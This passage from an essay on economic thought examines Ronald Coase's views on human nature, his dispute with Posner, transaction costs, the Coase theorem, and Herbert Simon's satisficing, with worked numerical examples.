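Coase turned to Adam Smith for a better account of human nature. *Adam Smith's View of Man* (Coase 1976) draws mainly on *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, the book on moral psychology that Smith published in 1759, seventeen years before *The Wealth of Nations*. In Smith's account, people are full of self-love, but they also feel sympathy because they imagine themselves in other people's places. This habit leads them to imagine how they look from outside. Smith called the imagined observer the impartial spectator, which Coase treats as another name for conscience.

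Smith illustrated the difference between sympathy and conscience with an earthquake that destroys China. A humane European would express his sorrow and then sleep soundly, although he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger in the morning. Yet he would not let a hundred million people die to save the finger. In Coase's reading, his regard for his own character stops him, since he may feel nothing for the Chinese but could not live with himself if he let them die. Coase added that the size of the sacrifice still matters. The man would probably refuse to give up his arms and legs to save only a hundred people.

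Sympathy is strongest for family, weaker for friends and neighbours, and weakest for strangers. Coase thought this strengthened Smith's argument for markets. People depend every day on the work of many others they will never meet, and could not rely on the kindness of them all. In a market, a baker feeds people he doesn't know and might not like, because it is in his own interest.

Self-love also leads to self-deceit. According to Smith, people overrate their abilities and their luck, which is why they buy lottery tickets, invest in gold mines and become lawyers. Coase concluded that Smith "would not have thought it sensible to treat man as a rational utility-maximiser".

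Much of this psychology is compatible with the model. A utility function can include other people's lives or a person's own self-respect, and in Coase's version of the China example the European even responds to price. Self-deceit raises a harder problem. Suppose, treating utility as equal to money for simplicity, that a lottery ticket costs 1 and gives one chance in 1,000 of winning 500, for an average payout of 0.50. A buyer who thinks her chance is one in 400 expects it to pay 1.25, so she buys it. An economist can still describe her as maximising expected utility, given her beliefs, but he can't infer from her purchase that the ticket is good for her. Smith's account is therefore a weaker objection to predicting choices with the model than to using choices as a measure of welfare.

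Coase explained human preferences by natural selection. He wrote in 1988 that our ancestors lived in hunting bands for millions of years, and that the preferences we have are those that helped them survive. Smith had noticed that parents usually love their children more than children love their parents, and that the continuation of the species depends on this. Smith wrote a century before Darwin and could only attribute the arrangement to Nature, but Coase could explain it by natural selection.

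Coase hoped that sociobiologists, who study social behaviour as a product of evolution, would eventually describe human nature in enough detail for economists to derive people's preferences from it. Until then, he did not expect economists to make much progress on the subject. This hope is hard to reconcile with his essay on Black. A consistent set of preferences derived from biology would complete the maximising model by specifying what people maximise. Biologists' findings would undermine the model only if they showed that evolution had given people conflicting drives and no stable way of ranking them.

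### Whether economists would keep the new territory

Coase presented the paper that became "Economics and Contiguous Disciplines" at a conference in Kiel in 1975. He argued that competition sets the boundaries between disciplines, much as it determines what a firm produces. He thought economists were probably moving into law and sociology to look for subjects in which they could have some success, not because they had solved the problems of the economy.

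Coase asked whether economists who had moved into other fields would stay there. Scholars may form a profession because they share techniques, a theoretical approach or a subject, and Coase believed that in the long run the subject usually matters most. His example was linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest combination of inputs to produce a given result. It has uses in nutrition and oil refining, but nobody expects economists to take over those fields, because nutritionists and engineers can learn the mathematics or find someone better at it.

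Coase thought Becker's approach was a more serious basis for expanding economics into other subjects than any technique, but he doubted it would work as well outside markets, where people have different purposes, may behave less consistently and act within institutions that take years to understand. Economists would also have to do without the measuring rod of money, which had given their own subject its precision.

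Economists did bring some advantages to these fields, including the habit of looking at a social system as a whole and a few simple truths such as the law of demand. But lawyers and political scientists could learn these too, and would then know more about the subject than the economists did. Coase therefore expected economists to withdraw from some of the areas they had entered, but to stay where they needed to study another social system to understand the economy. An economist can't explain a market, for example, without knowing what the law of property allows people to sell.

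Lawyers did learn economics, as Coase had predicted, but economists did not withdraw and still publish a great deal on crime, schools and the family. Their statistical skill, which Coase considered a fragile basis for a lasting move into these fields, seems to have helped keep them there. His other forecast has held up better. The 2024 Nobel Prize in economics went to Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who study how political institutions arise and affect prosperity.

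### Posner's answer

Richard Posner, a federal judge trained as a lawyer, wrote the leading textbook on the economic analysis of law. In 1993 he published two articles on Coase. *The New Institutional Economics Meets Law and Economics* (Posner 1993) discussed Coase together with the economists who had built on his idea of transaction costs. The other, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, dealt only with Coase's method. In *Coase on Law and Economics*, Cameron describes the dispute in detail and mostly takes Coase's side.

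Posner's central argument was that Coase and his opponents meant different things by economics, a point he later restated in *Keynes and Coase* (Posner, 2009). Coase held the older conception, in which economists study the economic system with whatever tools are available. In the newer one, they apply the model of rational choice to any area of behaviour where it might prove fruitful. On this view, a study of marriage is as much economics as a study of wheat prices, so economists who write about marriage have not abandoned their subject.

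This explains why the two men talked past each other, but it does not settle who was right, because scholars can do both kinds of work and call either economics. Posner's other arguments had more substance. Cameron reports that Posner thought Coase distrusted formal models because they hold only approximately, since people are not rational maximisers and markets are never in equilibrium. Friedman, Becker and Stigler used such models anyway, because a simplified model can reveal complexities that common sense would miss.

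Posner also denied that a shared subject holds a discipline together, since many non-economists study the economy. He was puzzled that Coase took so little interest in the law and economics movement, which Coase's work had inspired. Posner considered it probably the most influential movement in American legal scholarship of the previous quarter-century. He attributed Coase's attitude to an English distrust of theory and to long intellectual isolation, though he admitted that this method had served Coase very well.

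### What Coase left unanswered

Coase (1993), in *Coase on Posner on Coase*, replied to the first article in three pages of the same journal issue. He wrote that Posner's paper had amused him at first and reminded him of an account of Marshall lecturing on the reformer Henry George, in which Marshall resembled a boa constrictor that slobbered over its victim before swallowing it. Klein (2010), in *Posner on Institutions and Organizations, Round Two*, reprints another passage, in which Coase, then 82, complained of a "highly inaccurate account of my views". Coase also called the rational model of behaviour "meaningless", and Posner (1993), in *Reply to Coase and Williamson*, criticised him for it.

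Coase's charge that the assumption is meaningless is hard to reconcile with his essay on Black. If cyclical choices would force economists to abandon the model, the model must have a meaning that those choices contradict. The charge is fair against a loose version of the assumption, in which people maximise something or other, because an economist can always find something that fits. The strict version has a clear meaning, since it requires a complete and transitive ranking, and the better objection to it is that it is false. Coase used both objections without separating the two versions.

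Mäki (1998), in *Against Posner against Coase against Theory*, found that Coase had resisted Posner's diagnosis without answering it, and wrote an answer that Coase might have given. Mäki argued that Posner, in calling Coase hostile to theory, had used "theory" in several senses and had confused Coase's attitude to theory with his achievements in it. Cameron defends Coase on similar grounds. Coase disliked theory when it was detached from the economy, and compared such theory to studying the circulation of the blood without a body. This limited defence succeeds, since Coase's explanation of why firms exist is itself a quite abstract theory.

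The dangerous road shows that economists can make some predictions without the maximising model, but it does not answer Posner's point about approximation. The model may still be useful for bargaining or for choices among gambles, where the law of demand gives little help, and Coase offered no alternative for such cases. He had lectured against Friedman's view that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. But a critic who wins that argument must still say what should replace an unrealistic model that works tolerably well. In *Ronald Coase and the Methodology of Economics* (2011), Sam Peltzman accepts much of Coase's criticism of how economists test their theories, and even finds it understated, but argues that economists gain a useful rigour by pretending to be more scientific than they are.

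Coase also did not answer the objection to defining economics by its subject matter, which is that sociologists study firms and lawyers study markets without becoming economists. He had accepted in the 1970s that scholars with different approaches might continue to work on the same question, which suggests that approach helps distinguish one discipline from another.

### Posner after the crash

Posner reconsidered his criticism of Coase in 2009, in a paper for a Chicago conference in Coase's honour. The financial crash of September 2008, which surprised most economists, had led him to read John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) for the first time, and he recognised in it the approach he had criticised in Coase. Keynes and Coase both studied people as they are and had little interest in defining rational behaviour precisely. Posner now thought that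 Keynes's informal analysis gave more insight into the crisis than the increasingly mathematical work of the following 75 years.

Posner was especially impressed by what Keynes had written about uncertainty. A gambler can calculate the odds at roulette, but nobody has a scientific basis for calculating the price of copper twenty years ahead. In the standard model, an investor multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, but here she has no probability she can defend. Keynes observed that people invest anyway, out of a spontaneous urge to act that he called animal spirits. A defender of the model could reply by citing the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 proof that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as though she had assigned probabilities. But the proof does not show that investors satisfy the axioms, or that their implied probabilities have any basis.

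Posner retreated only partly. He stood by his description of Coase's method, and he thought the approach Coase shared with Keynes held the most promise in macroeconomics, the study of booms, slumps and unemployment, which was not Coase's field. Keynes, unlike Coase, also used equilibrium extensively. The crash is weak evidence for Coase's view of consumers, because economists may fail to foresee a banking crisis and still be right about how people respond to the price of fish.

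Posner ended by puzzling over Coase's extreme hostility to regulation, since governments should have plenty to do if people are poor at pursuing their own interests and markets are never in equilibrium. He could find no theory of government behind it. Coase seemed to rely on case studies, such as those of the British Post Office, American broadcasting and lighthouses, and Posner presumed that Coase had picked cases where government was likely to fail.

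Coase's essay on Smith, which Posner does not discuss, supplies part of an answer. Politicians have the same failings as everyone else, and when they feel benevolent they tend to favour their families, friends and parties. Private individuals usually suffer for their own folly, and the fear of bankruptcy makes most of them careful, whereas a minister who bankrupts a nation may keep his own fortune. But this argument works only where people bear the losses from their own mistakes. A factory owner whose smoke spoils his neighbours' washing loses nothing by it unless the law or a bargain makes him pay, and Coase's case against regulating him depends on transaction costs. The essay also does not answer the complaint about Coase's choice of cases, since it gives reasons why officials may do badly but no evidence of how often they do worse than the market.

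## Coase on firms, markets and the judgment of efficiency

### Why firms have managers

Coase's argument about factory smoke depends on transaction costs, an idea he first used to explain why firms have managers. As a student at the London School of Economics in 1931, he joined the seminar of Arnold Plant, who taught that competition, working through prices, provides all the coordination an economy needs. Yet firms paid managers to coordinate. Lenin had said that Russia would run its economy as one big factory, and many Western economists thought this impossible, although the West had some extremely large factories. Coase (1991) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, that he found an answer by the summer of 1932 and presented it that October in a lecture at Dundee. He published it in 1937 as "The Nature of the Firm".

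Coase observed that a workman who moves from one department of a firm to another does so because someone orders him to, not because prices have changed. If using the market cost nothing, he could sell each piece of work separately to whoever wanted it, and nobody would need to give him orders. But buyers and sellers have to find out what the prices are and negotiate a contract for each exchange. One long contract saves the trouble of negotiating many short ones, but a buyer cannot say years ahead exactly what he will want. An employment contract deals with this problem by leaving the details open. The worker agrees, in return for a wage, to do what the employer tells him, within limits.

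Coase argued that managing has its own costs, which rise as a firm grows and keep a single firm from producing everything, despite the savings managing brings. The person in charge makes more mistakes about where to put people and materials, especially when the work is varied or spread over a wide area. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out through the market or organising it in another firm.

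Suppose a furniture maker needs four parts, and buying each one from outside costs 5 in searching and bargaining. Managing the work in-house would cost 2 for the first part, 3 for the second, 5 for the third and 8 for the fourth. If making and buying otherwise cost the same, the firm makes the first two parts, buys the fourth, and can do either for the third.

Other economists had different explanations for why firms exist. Maurice Dobb thought that the division of labour would collapse into chaos unless someone integrated it, but Coase replied that prices already do that. Frank Knight traced the firm to uncertainty. He argued that confident people guarantee cautious ones a wage, but only if they can direct the work. Coase pointed out that customers guarantee independent contractors a price without directing their work.

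Coase's theory also has testable consequences. A sales tax falls on exchanges between firms but not on the same work inside one firm, so it should make firms larger. The effect of the telephone is harder to predict, because it makes distant workers easier to manage but also makes distant suppliers easier to deal with. Firms will grow only if the first effect is stronger.

### The rules of an exchange

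Transaction costs also help to explain how markets are organised. Coase pointed out that the members of stock and commodity exchanges, which economists often cite as examples of nearly perfect competition, regulate one another in great detail. They decide what members may trade, at what hours and on what terms they must settle, and they have their own procedures for resolving disputes. Traders mostly obey because the right to trade on the exchange is too valuable to lose. The organisers of medieval English fairs, under a franchise from the king, similarly kept order and held a "court of piepowder" to settle quarrels.

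Coase argued that an exchange's rules can widen the market by making trade cheaper, whereas economists often assumed that members wrote them to restrain competition. Adam Smith had warned that dealers always want to narrow the competition, but he said in the same passage that they also want to widen the market. Coase's argument seems right for rules about settlement, but members of an exchange have both motives. Until 1975, the New York Stock Exchange also made its members charge fixed minimum commissions, which made trading more expensive.

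### Cattle, crops and the law

Coase came to the subject of law through his work on radio. In 1959 he proposed that the American government sell broadcasting frequencies to the highest bidders, which raised the question of what rights a buyer would get. A frequency is of little use if other people can interfere with it, so the buyer needs a right to do certain things and to stop other people from doing others. Several economists at Chicago thought the analysis was mistaken, so Coase restated it at greater length in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960).

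One of Coase's examples was a London court case of 1879. A confectioner had used the same noisy mortars for decades when a doctor built a consulting room against his kitchen and found that the noise kept him from hearing his patients' chests. The court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase argued that harm runs in both directions, since protecting the doctor harms the confectioner, and that the problem is to avoid the more serious harm. Economists had usually asked how to restrain the person who causes the harm. If the two men could bargain freely, the confectioner could buy the right to carry on, provided it was worth more to him than quiet was to the doctor. If the confectioner had won the case, the doctor could have paid him to stop.

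Coase worked out the argument with a farmer and a rancher whose cattle stray onto the farmer's land. The crop sells for $1 a ton, and a fence would cost $9 a year. The damage depends on the size of the herd:

| Steers in the herd | Crop lost per year (tons) | Loss added by the last steer (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 |

If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, a third steer costs him $3 a year on top of his other expenses, and he will keep it only if the meat is worth more than the total. With four steers he would owe $10, so he would rather build the fence.

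If the law does not make the rancher pay for crop damage, the farmer would give him up to $3 a year to keep two steers instead of three. If the rancher keeps the third steer, he gives up that $3, an opportunity cost. The third steer therefore costs him $3 whether or not he is liable for the damage.

Coase did not specify the rancher's profits, so suppose that, before counting any crop damage, the first steer earns $4 a year, the second $3, the third $2 and the fourth $1. A rancher who is liable for the damage stops at two steers, because the third would earn $2 and cost him $3.

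If the rancher is not liable and makes no bargain, he keeps all four steers. The farmer then builds the fence for $9 rather than lose $10 of crops. With only two steers he would lose $3 of crops, so he would pay the rancher up to $6 a year to keep the smaller herd. The rancher would give up $3 of profit and will accept anything above that. They settle on, say, $4.50, and the herd is again two. This size also gives them the most to share, since $7 of profit less $3 of lost crops leaves $4, and no other herd leaves more than $3.

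The law still decides who pays whom. The rancher ends up with $4 a year if he is liable and $11.50 if he is not. Critics objected that this difference in income changes what people can afford, and so may change what they buy and what is profitable to produce. Coase replied that land prices would already reflect a known law, since a buyer would pay less for a ranch whose owner had to compensate the neighbours. He conceded that the objection could hold for rights that nobody had foreseen, but thought the effect would normally be too small to matter.

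Bargaining can also reduce the loss the cattle cause. Coase imagined a strip of land that yields a crop worth $12 and costs $10 to cultivate, so that the farmer gains $2. If the cattle would destroy $3 of the crop, a liable rancher would pay up to $3 for the farmer to leave the strip bare, and the farmer would accept anything over $2. Their agreement would reduce society's loss of net output from $3 to $2. If the law made the rancher pay for damaged crops but left no room for a bargain, the farmer would keep cultivating the strip and the cattle would keep damaging the crop.

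All this assumes that bargaining is free. Cutting the herd from four to two gains the farmer $6 a year and costs the rancher $3, so together they are $3 better off. If the agreement costs more than that to negotiate and enforce, they will not make it. The rancher keeps four steers, the farmer builds the fence, and they have $1 to share instead of $4. With these figures, making the rancher liable would be better, because he would then keep two steers without any negotiation.

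In another of Coase's examples, liability makes matters worse. Ranchers could prevent all the damage for $80 and farmers could prevent it for $50, but neither group can afford to bargain with the other. If the ranchers are liable, they will spend the $80; otherwise, the farmers will spend only $50. The better law puts the burden on whoever can avoid the harm more cheaply, and a court can't know who that is without looking at the facts.

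### The world Coase wanted economists to leave

George Stigler named the "Coase theorem" in 1966. In his version, private and social costs are equal under perfect competition, so whoever makes a decision bears its full cost. Medema (2011), in *The Coase Theorem*, quotes more than a dozen versions, many of which contradict one another. In most versions, if rights are clear and bargaining is free, people will use resources efficiently whoever holds the rights at the start. In many, they will also use resources in the same way regardless of who first holds the rights.

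Coase meant this as a "stepping stone" to the study of an economy in which transactions are costly, but many readers took it as an argument for leaving markets alone. He was criticising Arthur Pigou of Cambridge. Pigou's *Economics of Welfare* (1920) had taught economists to deal with smoke and similar harms mainly by taxing them. The standard theory behind these taxes assumed that transactions cost nothing. If that were true, the people affected would already have bargained away any harm worth removing, and the tax would be unnecessary. An economist defending the tax must therefore include transaction costs in the theory.

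A world without transaction costs would be very strange. It would have no firms, because, as Coase argued in 1937, firms exist to save on the costs of using the market. Stigler added that it would have no insurance companies, and that people would pay monopolists to behave like competitors. Since it would cost nothing to speed up a transaction, Coase wrote, "eternity can be experienced in a split second". In 1981 he compared studying this world to foretelling the future from the entrails of a goose. Other economists called it Coasian, but he protested that it was the world of modern economic theory, which he had hoped to persuade them to leave.

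Medema considers the theorem logically correct but thinks it applies directly to almost no real case. Economics journals alone have published more than a thousand articles about it, which suggests that Coase's choice of starting point backfired. He had described a world without transaction costs to dismiss it, but economists found that world easier to analyse than the one he wanted them to study.

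### Comparing arrangements that could exist

Coase's rule for judging policy follows from his view that every way of handling a harm costs something. Neighbours can bargain, one firm can buy all the properties and balance the effects itself, or the government can impose a tax or regulation. People can also put up with the harm, which is the best choice if every remedy costs more than it is worth. Coase wanted economists to start with the existing situation, work out all the effects of a proposed change, and ask whether the new situation would be better overall. He counted it as better if the market value of production would be higher, though he agreed with Knight that such questions ultimately belong to aesthetics and morals.

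He contrasted this with blackboard economics, in which a teacher with all the necessary information fixes prices, imposes taxes and hands out subsidies, a job that no one in a real government has. His main example was marginal cost pricing, a policy that Harold Hotelling, Abba Lerner and other distinguished economists supported in the 1930s and 1940s. It sets a product's price at the cost of supplying one more unit. If the price is higher, some people go without a product that they value at more than it would cost to supply them. But where a service is expensive to set up and cheap to extend, a price equal to marginal cost will not cover the total cost. Supporters of the policy wanted the government to pay the difference.

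Coase objected that nobody would then find out whether consumers valued the service at its full cost, because they would never have to pay it. The government would also need to tax other goods to raise the subsidy, which would push their prices above marginal cost. He later came to think the worst effect would be on management, since a government that pays for a service will want a say in running it.

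In a similar example about smoke, a factory does $100 of damage a year to its neighbours. A tax equal to the damage leads the owner to install a device that costs $90. But if the neighbours could have avoided the smoke by moving, at a cost of $40, the tax has wasted $50. A perfectly informed government could set a better tax, but Coase could not imagine how a government would collect the necessary information about individual preferences.

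Harold Demsetz attacked the same error in "Information and Efficiency" (1969), calling it the "nirvana approach". He was replying to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that private firms invest too little in invention because research is risky and an inventor cannot capture the full value of a discovery. Arrow concluded that governments or other bodies outside the market should finance more research. Demsetz answered that Arrow had found a gap between the market and an ideal, but had not shown that a real government agency would come closer to that ideal.

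A policy that brings the economy closer to the ideal in one respect may still make it worse overall. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one of the conditions for an efficient economy cannot be met, meeting more of the others is not necessarily an improvement.

Take a monopolist whose product costs him 2 a unit to make. Each unit also does 4 of damage to the neighbours, and nobody can make him pay for it. At a price of p, buyers take 10 − p units. His profit is

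(p − 2)(10 − p),

which is largest at a price of 6, when he sells 4 units. That price happens to equal the full cost of a unit, 2 + 4, so he sells to exactly the buyers who value the product at more than it costs society.

Now the government breaks up the monopoly. Competition lowers the price to 2, the firms' own cost, as the ideal requires, and sales rise to 8. But buyers value the extra four units at less than 6 each. The loss on those units totals 8, which cancels the whole gain from the first four. The government has corrected the high price, but that price had been limiting pollution.

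With different numbers, breaking up the monopoly would help, so the theorem does not rule out improvement. It does mean that an economist has to work out the effects of each change, as Coase wanted. It also counts against the belief that removing regulations one at a time must bring the economy closer to efficiency with each removal.

Pigou had stated Coase's rule himself. He warned economists not to compare imperfect markets with the best adjustment they could imagine, and he knew that officials might be ignorant or corrupt. But he believed that independent commissions largely solved this problem. One of his examples was America's railway commission, created in 1887. Coase noticed that Pigou called it "recently developed" in every edition of his book up to 1952 and never asked how well it worked.

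Coase was not entirely consistent either. He said that economic theory could not establish a presumption for or against government action, because the answer depends on the facts. He then claimed that harmful side effects are so common that there is a presumption against government action. But the frequency of such effects does not show that governments handle them badly. He had better evidence in recent American studies, on subjects from agriculture to zoning, which in his reading found that regulation had commonly made matters worse. His rule that the answer depends on the facts requires studies of that kind, though they provide little evidence about regulations that nobody had yet tried.

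### Whether everything becomes efficient

Carl Dahlman argued in "The Problem of Externality" (1979) that transaction costs should be treated like transport costs. A farmer is not considered inefficient for selling wheat at home when carrying it to the next town would cost more than the extra he would get there. Likewise, neighbours who put up with smoke because an agreement would cost more than it is worth have done the best they can under the constraints they face. On this view, every equilibrium is efficient. An economist who calls the smoke inefficient is really claiming that the government could do better, and nothing in the theory supports that claim.

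Guido Calabresi, one of the founders of the economic analysis of law, took the argument further in "The Pointlessness of Pareto" (1991). If people knew of a Pareto improvement that was feasible and worth the effort and expense, they would have made it already, so an adviser will never find one ready to be carried out. The remaining changes either hurt somebody or depend on new knowledge.

Richard Posner's writing on employment law illustrates the danger. Kaufman (2012), in *Some Coasian Problems with Posnerian Law & Economics*, reports that Posner takes labour market outcomes to be mostly efficient, since otherwise the two sides would have negotiated something better. In the United States most employers can dismiss a worker at any time without giving a reason, and Posner cites this as further evidence that job security is inefficient. Kaufman objects that this treats every employment law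 as guilty until proven innocent. The inference works if workers and employers can bargain over dismissal at low cost. If they can't, we can learn little from the absence of job security about what it would be worth to them. One could reply that the outcome is efficient anyway, given the cost of bargaining, but no contract could contradict that claim.

Coase sometimes came close to this reasoning. In his opening essay he wrote that people leave a harm in place only because removing it would cost more than they would gain. But his own test, which compared the total value of production under different laws, does not make every outcome efficient. Take the example in which preventing the damage costs ranchers $80 and farmers $50. If the law makes the ranchers liable, $30 is wasted, and bargaining is too expensive for the two groups to avoid the waste themselves. A legislature could avoid it by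 changing the law. That would be a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, because the ranchers would gain more than the farmers lost, but not a Pareto improvement, because the farmers would have to start paying for prevention.

This solution requires figures like the $80 and the $50. An economist who infers from an arrangement's existence that it is efficient has not looked for them.

### Coase's own maximisers

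Although Coase rejected the rational maximiser of utility, the arguments in both of his famous articles depend on people taking the gains available to them. A firm replaces the market only if someone notices that managing is cheaper and acts on it. In his Nobel lecture, Coase relied partly on competition, since a firm with higher coordination costs than its rivals will not last. The rancher and the farmer have no rivals in their bargain, so they must work out the right herd size themselves.

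Paul Samuelson argued that self-interest cannot guarantee a better result, because two people who can deal only with each other may both hold out for a larger share and end with no agreement. He gave the example of his own secretary, who knew his ways so well that replacing her would be costly for him, while her knowledge of his kind of economics was worth little to anyone else. It is not obvious how they should divide this joint advantage. Coase accepted the logic but thought that such failures were rare. Nearly every sale of a house or a machine leaves a gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would take, yet people still buy houses and professors still employ secretaries. People who could never agree would usually have no income, and Coase assumed that most people are willing to "split the difference".

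That is a claim about human nature, and strict maximisers might do worse. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation, when it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile. They proved that no bargaining procedure can ensure, without an outside subsidy, that the two trade whenever it is worthwhile, because each has a reason to misstate what the deal is worth to him. A defender of the Coase theorem can answer that hidden information is a transaction cost, but this stretches the term to cover anything that prevents a bargain.

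Medema quotes several versions of the theorem, including one from 1982 by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, which assumes that producers maximise profit, consumers maximise expected utility and all of them know one another's circumstances. Hoffman and Spitzer also tested the theorem on pairs of students, who chose among options that paid the two of them different amounts. A coin toss gave one student the right to choose alone if they failed to agree. Most pairs took the option with the largest total, as the theorem predicts. Many then split the money equally, although the student in control could have had more by choosing alone. These pairs reached the efficient outcome without each student maximising their own earnings, much as Coase expected, though they were dealing face to face over small sums.

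Coase's results therefore need less than a full utility function, at least in business, where both sides can count their gains in money. They are harder to apply to a householder who wants quiet. If he would pay at most $100 for silence but would demand $300 to give it up, a neighbour who values making noise at $200 will continue if the law allows it and stop if it does not, so the outcome depends on the law even when bargaining is free.

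Commentators also disagree about whether Coase used equilibrium or rejected it. *Equilibrium in Ronald Coase's Method* (1998) argues that he depended on it. On this reading, both articles start from an economy that adjusts instantly to every change, then add the costs of using the market and the option of government action. A reader of an earlier draft of the paper objected that equilibrium economics is the "blackboard economics" Coase despised.

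The two articles support the first view. The 1998 paper says that Coase avoided the word "equilibrium", but he wrote of "the equilibrium of the firm" in 1937 and of a "long-run equilibrium position" in 1960. His arguments also take the form of equilibrium arguments. A firm has reached its proper size when nobody can gain by moving a transaction in or out of it, and the herd stays at two because no further bargain would benefit both neighbours. He objected to equilibria worked out for a world without transaction costs.

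### Lighthouses and coal mines

Coase's best-known attempt to follow his own advice was a 1974 article on lighthouses. Economists from John Stuart Mill to Samuelson had used the lighthouse as an example of a service the government must provide, because a ship can see the light whether or not its owner has paid. Samuelson added that a charge would be undesirable even if it were possible, since one more ship costs the lighthouse nothing. Coase found that none of them seemed to have studied how lighthouses were run. In England, shipowners paid for the lights through charges that officials collected at the ports, and private individuals had built and operated many of the lighthouses. He argued that this system served shipowners better than general taxation would.

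Critics accepted that ships had paid but questioned how private the system was. David Van Zandt pointed out in 1993 that lighthouse owners had depended on the Crown to authorise, set and enforce their charges. Elodie Bertrand argued in 2006 that the history does not support the lesson later writers drew from it about private provision. Rosolino Candela and Vincent Geloso replied in 2018 with the case of a lightship in the Thames estuary. They found that its operators had collected payments in the 1730s without government enforcement, until Trinity House, the public lighthouse authority, forced out private competition.

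Coase's article refutes the claim that nobody can charge for a lighthouse. It is weaker on how the English system compared with tax finance, the question he considered decisive. He gave plausible reasons why shipowners would watch costs more closely if they were paying, but he did not measure the difference.

The theory of the firm had a similar gap. Unless someone measures the costs of managing and of using the market, an economist can explain a firm of any size by saying that these costs must have made that size the best. Oliver Williamson, who shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009, complained that Coase's idea had never been made "operational". Coase agreed, and admitted that he had not identified the factors that determine whether work is done within a firm or through the market. He thought economists would need much more data on real contracts to find them.

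Williamson proposed to predict the choice between market and firm from features of a transaction that an outsider can observe. The most important is how much value an investment would lose outside one relationship. Suppose a company builds a power station beside a coal mine. Before building, it could have chosen among many mines, but afterwards it has no other cheap source of coal. The mine may have no other nearby customer, so each can threaten to walk away unless the other improves its terms. A contract gives only partial protection, because people cannot foresee everything that might happen (Williamson borrowed this idea, bounded rationality, from Herbert Simon), and some will exploit whatever the contract leaves out. The more specialised the investment, the more likely the two sides should be to sign a long contract or merge.

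This prediction is testable, and it has done fairly well. In 1987 Paul Joskow examined more than 250 contracts between American coal suppliers and electricity companies, and found that the two sides signed longer contracts when their investments made them more dependent on each other, as when a power station stood next to the mine. His results support Williamson's account of why contracts differ, but they do not establish that the companies had chosen the cheapest arrangement available, which would require knowing what the alternatives would have cost.

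Coase himself doubted that threats of this kind explain many mergers. The standard example was General Motors' 1926 takeover of Fisher Body, which made its car bodies. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in 1978 that Fisher had been exploiting a long-term contract at General Motors' expense. Coase went through the records and concluded in 2000 that Fisher had not done this.

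## Simon and the psychologists: limits of knowledge and calculation

Bounded rationality, which Williamson applied to contracts, is Herbert Simon's term for choice by people with limited knowledge, time and ability to calculate. Simon thought these limits affected almost every serious decision, and that economists needed a different account of how people choose.

### What maximising demands

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon listed what the standard theory asks of a person. She must know her options and everything that could follow from each one. She must be able to rank all these consequences. If she is unsure which will occur, she must also know their probabilities. Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that people do such calculations when a choice has any complexity, though he admitted that the unconscious might be better at them than the conscious mind.

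Chess players know exactly which moves the rules allow, but finding the best one can still require more calculation than they can manage. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves of a middle game, eight by each player, could be played in about 10²⁴ ways. When he analysed two positions himself, he looked for a move that seemed to lead to a clear win and then checked his opponent's replies. He needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position. A player who uses this method looks for a good move and may never learn which move was best.

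Ranking the options is a separate difficulty. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, but have no common unit for measuring them. Simon suggested that she sets a minimum for each and accepts a job that meets all of them, so she does not need to decide how much salary a better climate is worth.

### Selling a house

Simon later named this way of choosing satisficing. It has four steps:

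1. Set a standard that an option must meet.
2. Examine the options one at a time.
3. Take the first option that meets the standard, and stop.
4. If acceptable options prove hard to find, lower the standard. If they are easy to find, raise it.

His main example was a person selling a house. Suppose she gets one offer a week, starts by holding out for $18,000, and lowers her minimum by $1,000 after each week without a sale.

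| Week | Her minimum | Offer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18,000 | $14,000 | Rejects |
| 2 | $17,000 | $15,500 | Rejects |
| 3 | $16,000 | $16,500 | Accepts |

A week later somebody might have offered $17,500. One might object that a sensible seller, who prefers more money to less, can't regard every price above her minimum as equally good. Simon answered that she would take the higher offer if she had both in front of her, but she has to accept or refuse the first before she hears the second.

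Satisficing gives a definite prediction here because the buyers arrive in an order the seller does not control. In chess it often gives no definite prediction, because a player will usually play the first forced checkmate they find, and Simon had no theory of which one that would be.

### Stigler's reply and the regress

Defenders of maximisation reply that the seller is maximising once we count the cost of searching. George Stigler provided the basis for this reply in "The Economics of Information" (1961), which treats the search for a good price like any other investment. A buyer should keep asking for quotes until the saving he expects from one more no longer covers the cost of getting it.

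Suppose our seller knows that each week's offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and that each week of waiting costs her $200. Let R be the lowest price she will accept. The chance that next week's offer beats R is (20,000 − R)/10,000, and an offer that beats it does so by (20,000 − R)/2 on average. She should set R so that the expected gain from waiting another week equals the cost:

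(20,000 − R)²/20,000 = 200, which gives R = 18,000.

She now behaves like a satisficer, taking the first offer that reaches $18,000, but her standard is the solution to a maximisation problem. The calculation also predicts how the standard will change. If waiting costs $800 a week, R falls to $16,000. In his fourth step, Simon says only that the standard drops when offers are disappointing, not how far.

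Simon knew this argument, because he had worked out the best acceptance price in an appendix to the 1955 paper. On any day, it equals what the seller can expect to get if she keeps the house and acts optimally from then on. But to calculate it she needs almost complete information about the offers she will receive in later periods. If offers actually run from $8,000 to $18,000, a seller who calculates a minimum of $18,000 from the wrong range, and sticks to it, will wait for ever. The seller in the table, who knows less and cuts her minimum each week, will find a buyer.

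The first seller could study the market before setting her price, but that takes time too, so she has to decide how much studying is worthwhile. That depends on how wrong her first guess is likely to be, and finding that out would take more time. Each decision about how to decide raises another of the same kind, a problem called the regress of optimal search. Simon did not use that term, but he made the underlying point when he wrote that choosers do not in general know the cost of finding alternatives.

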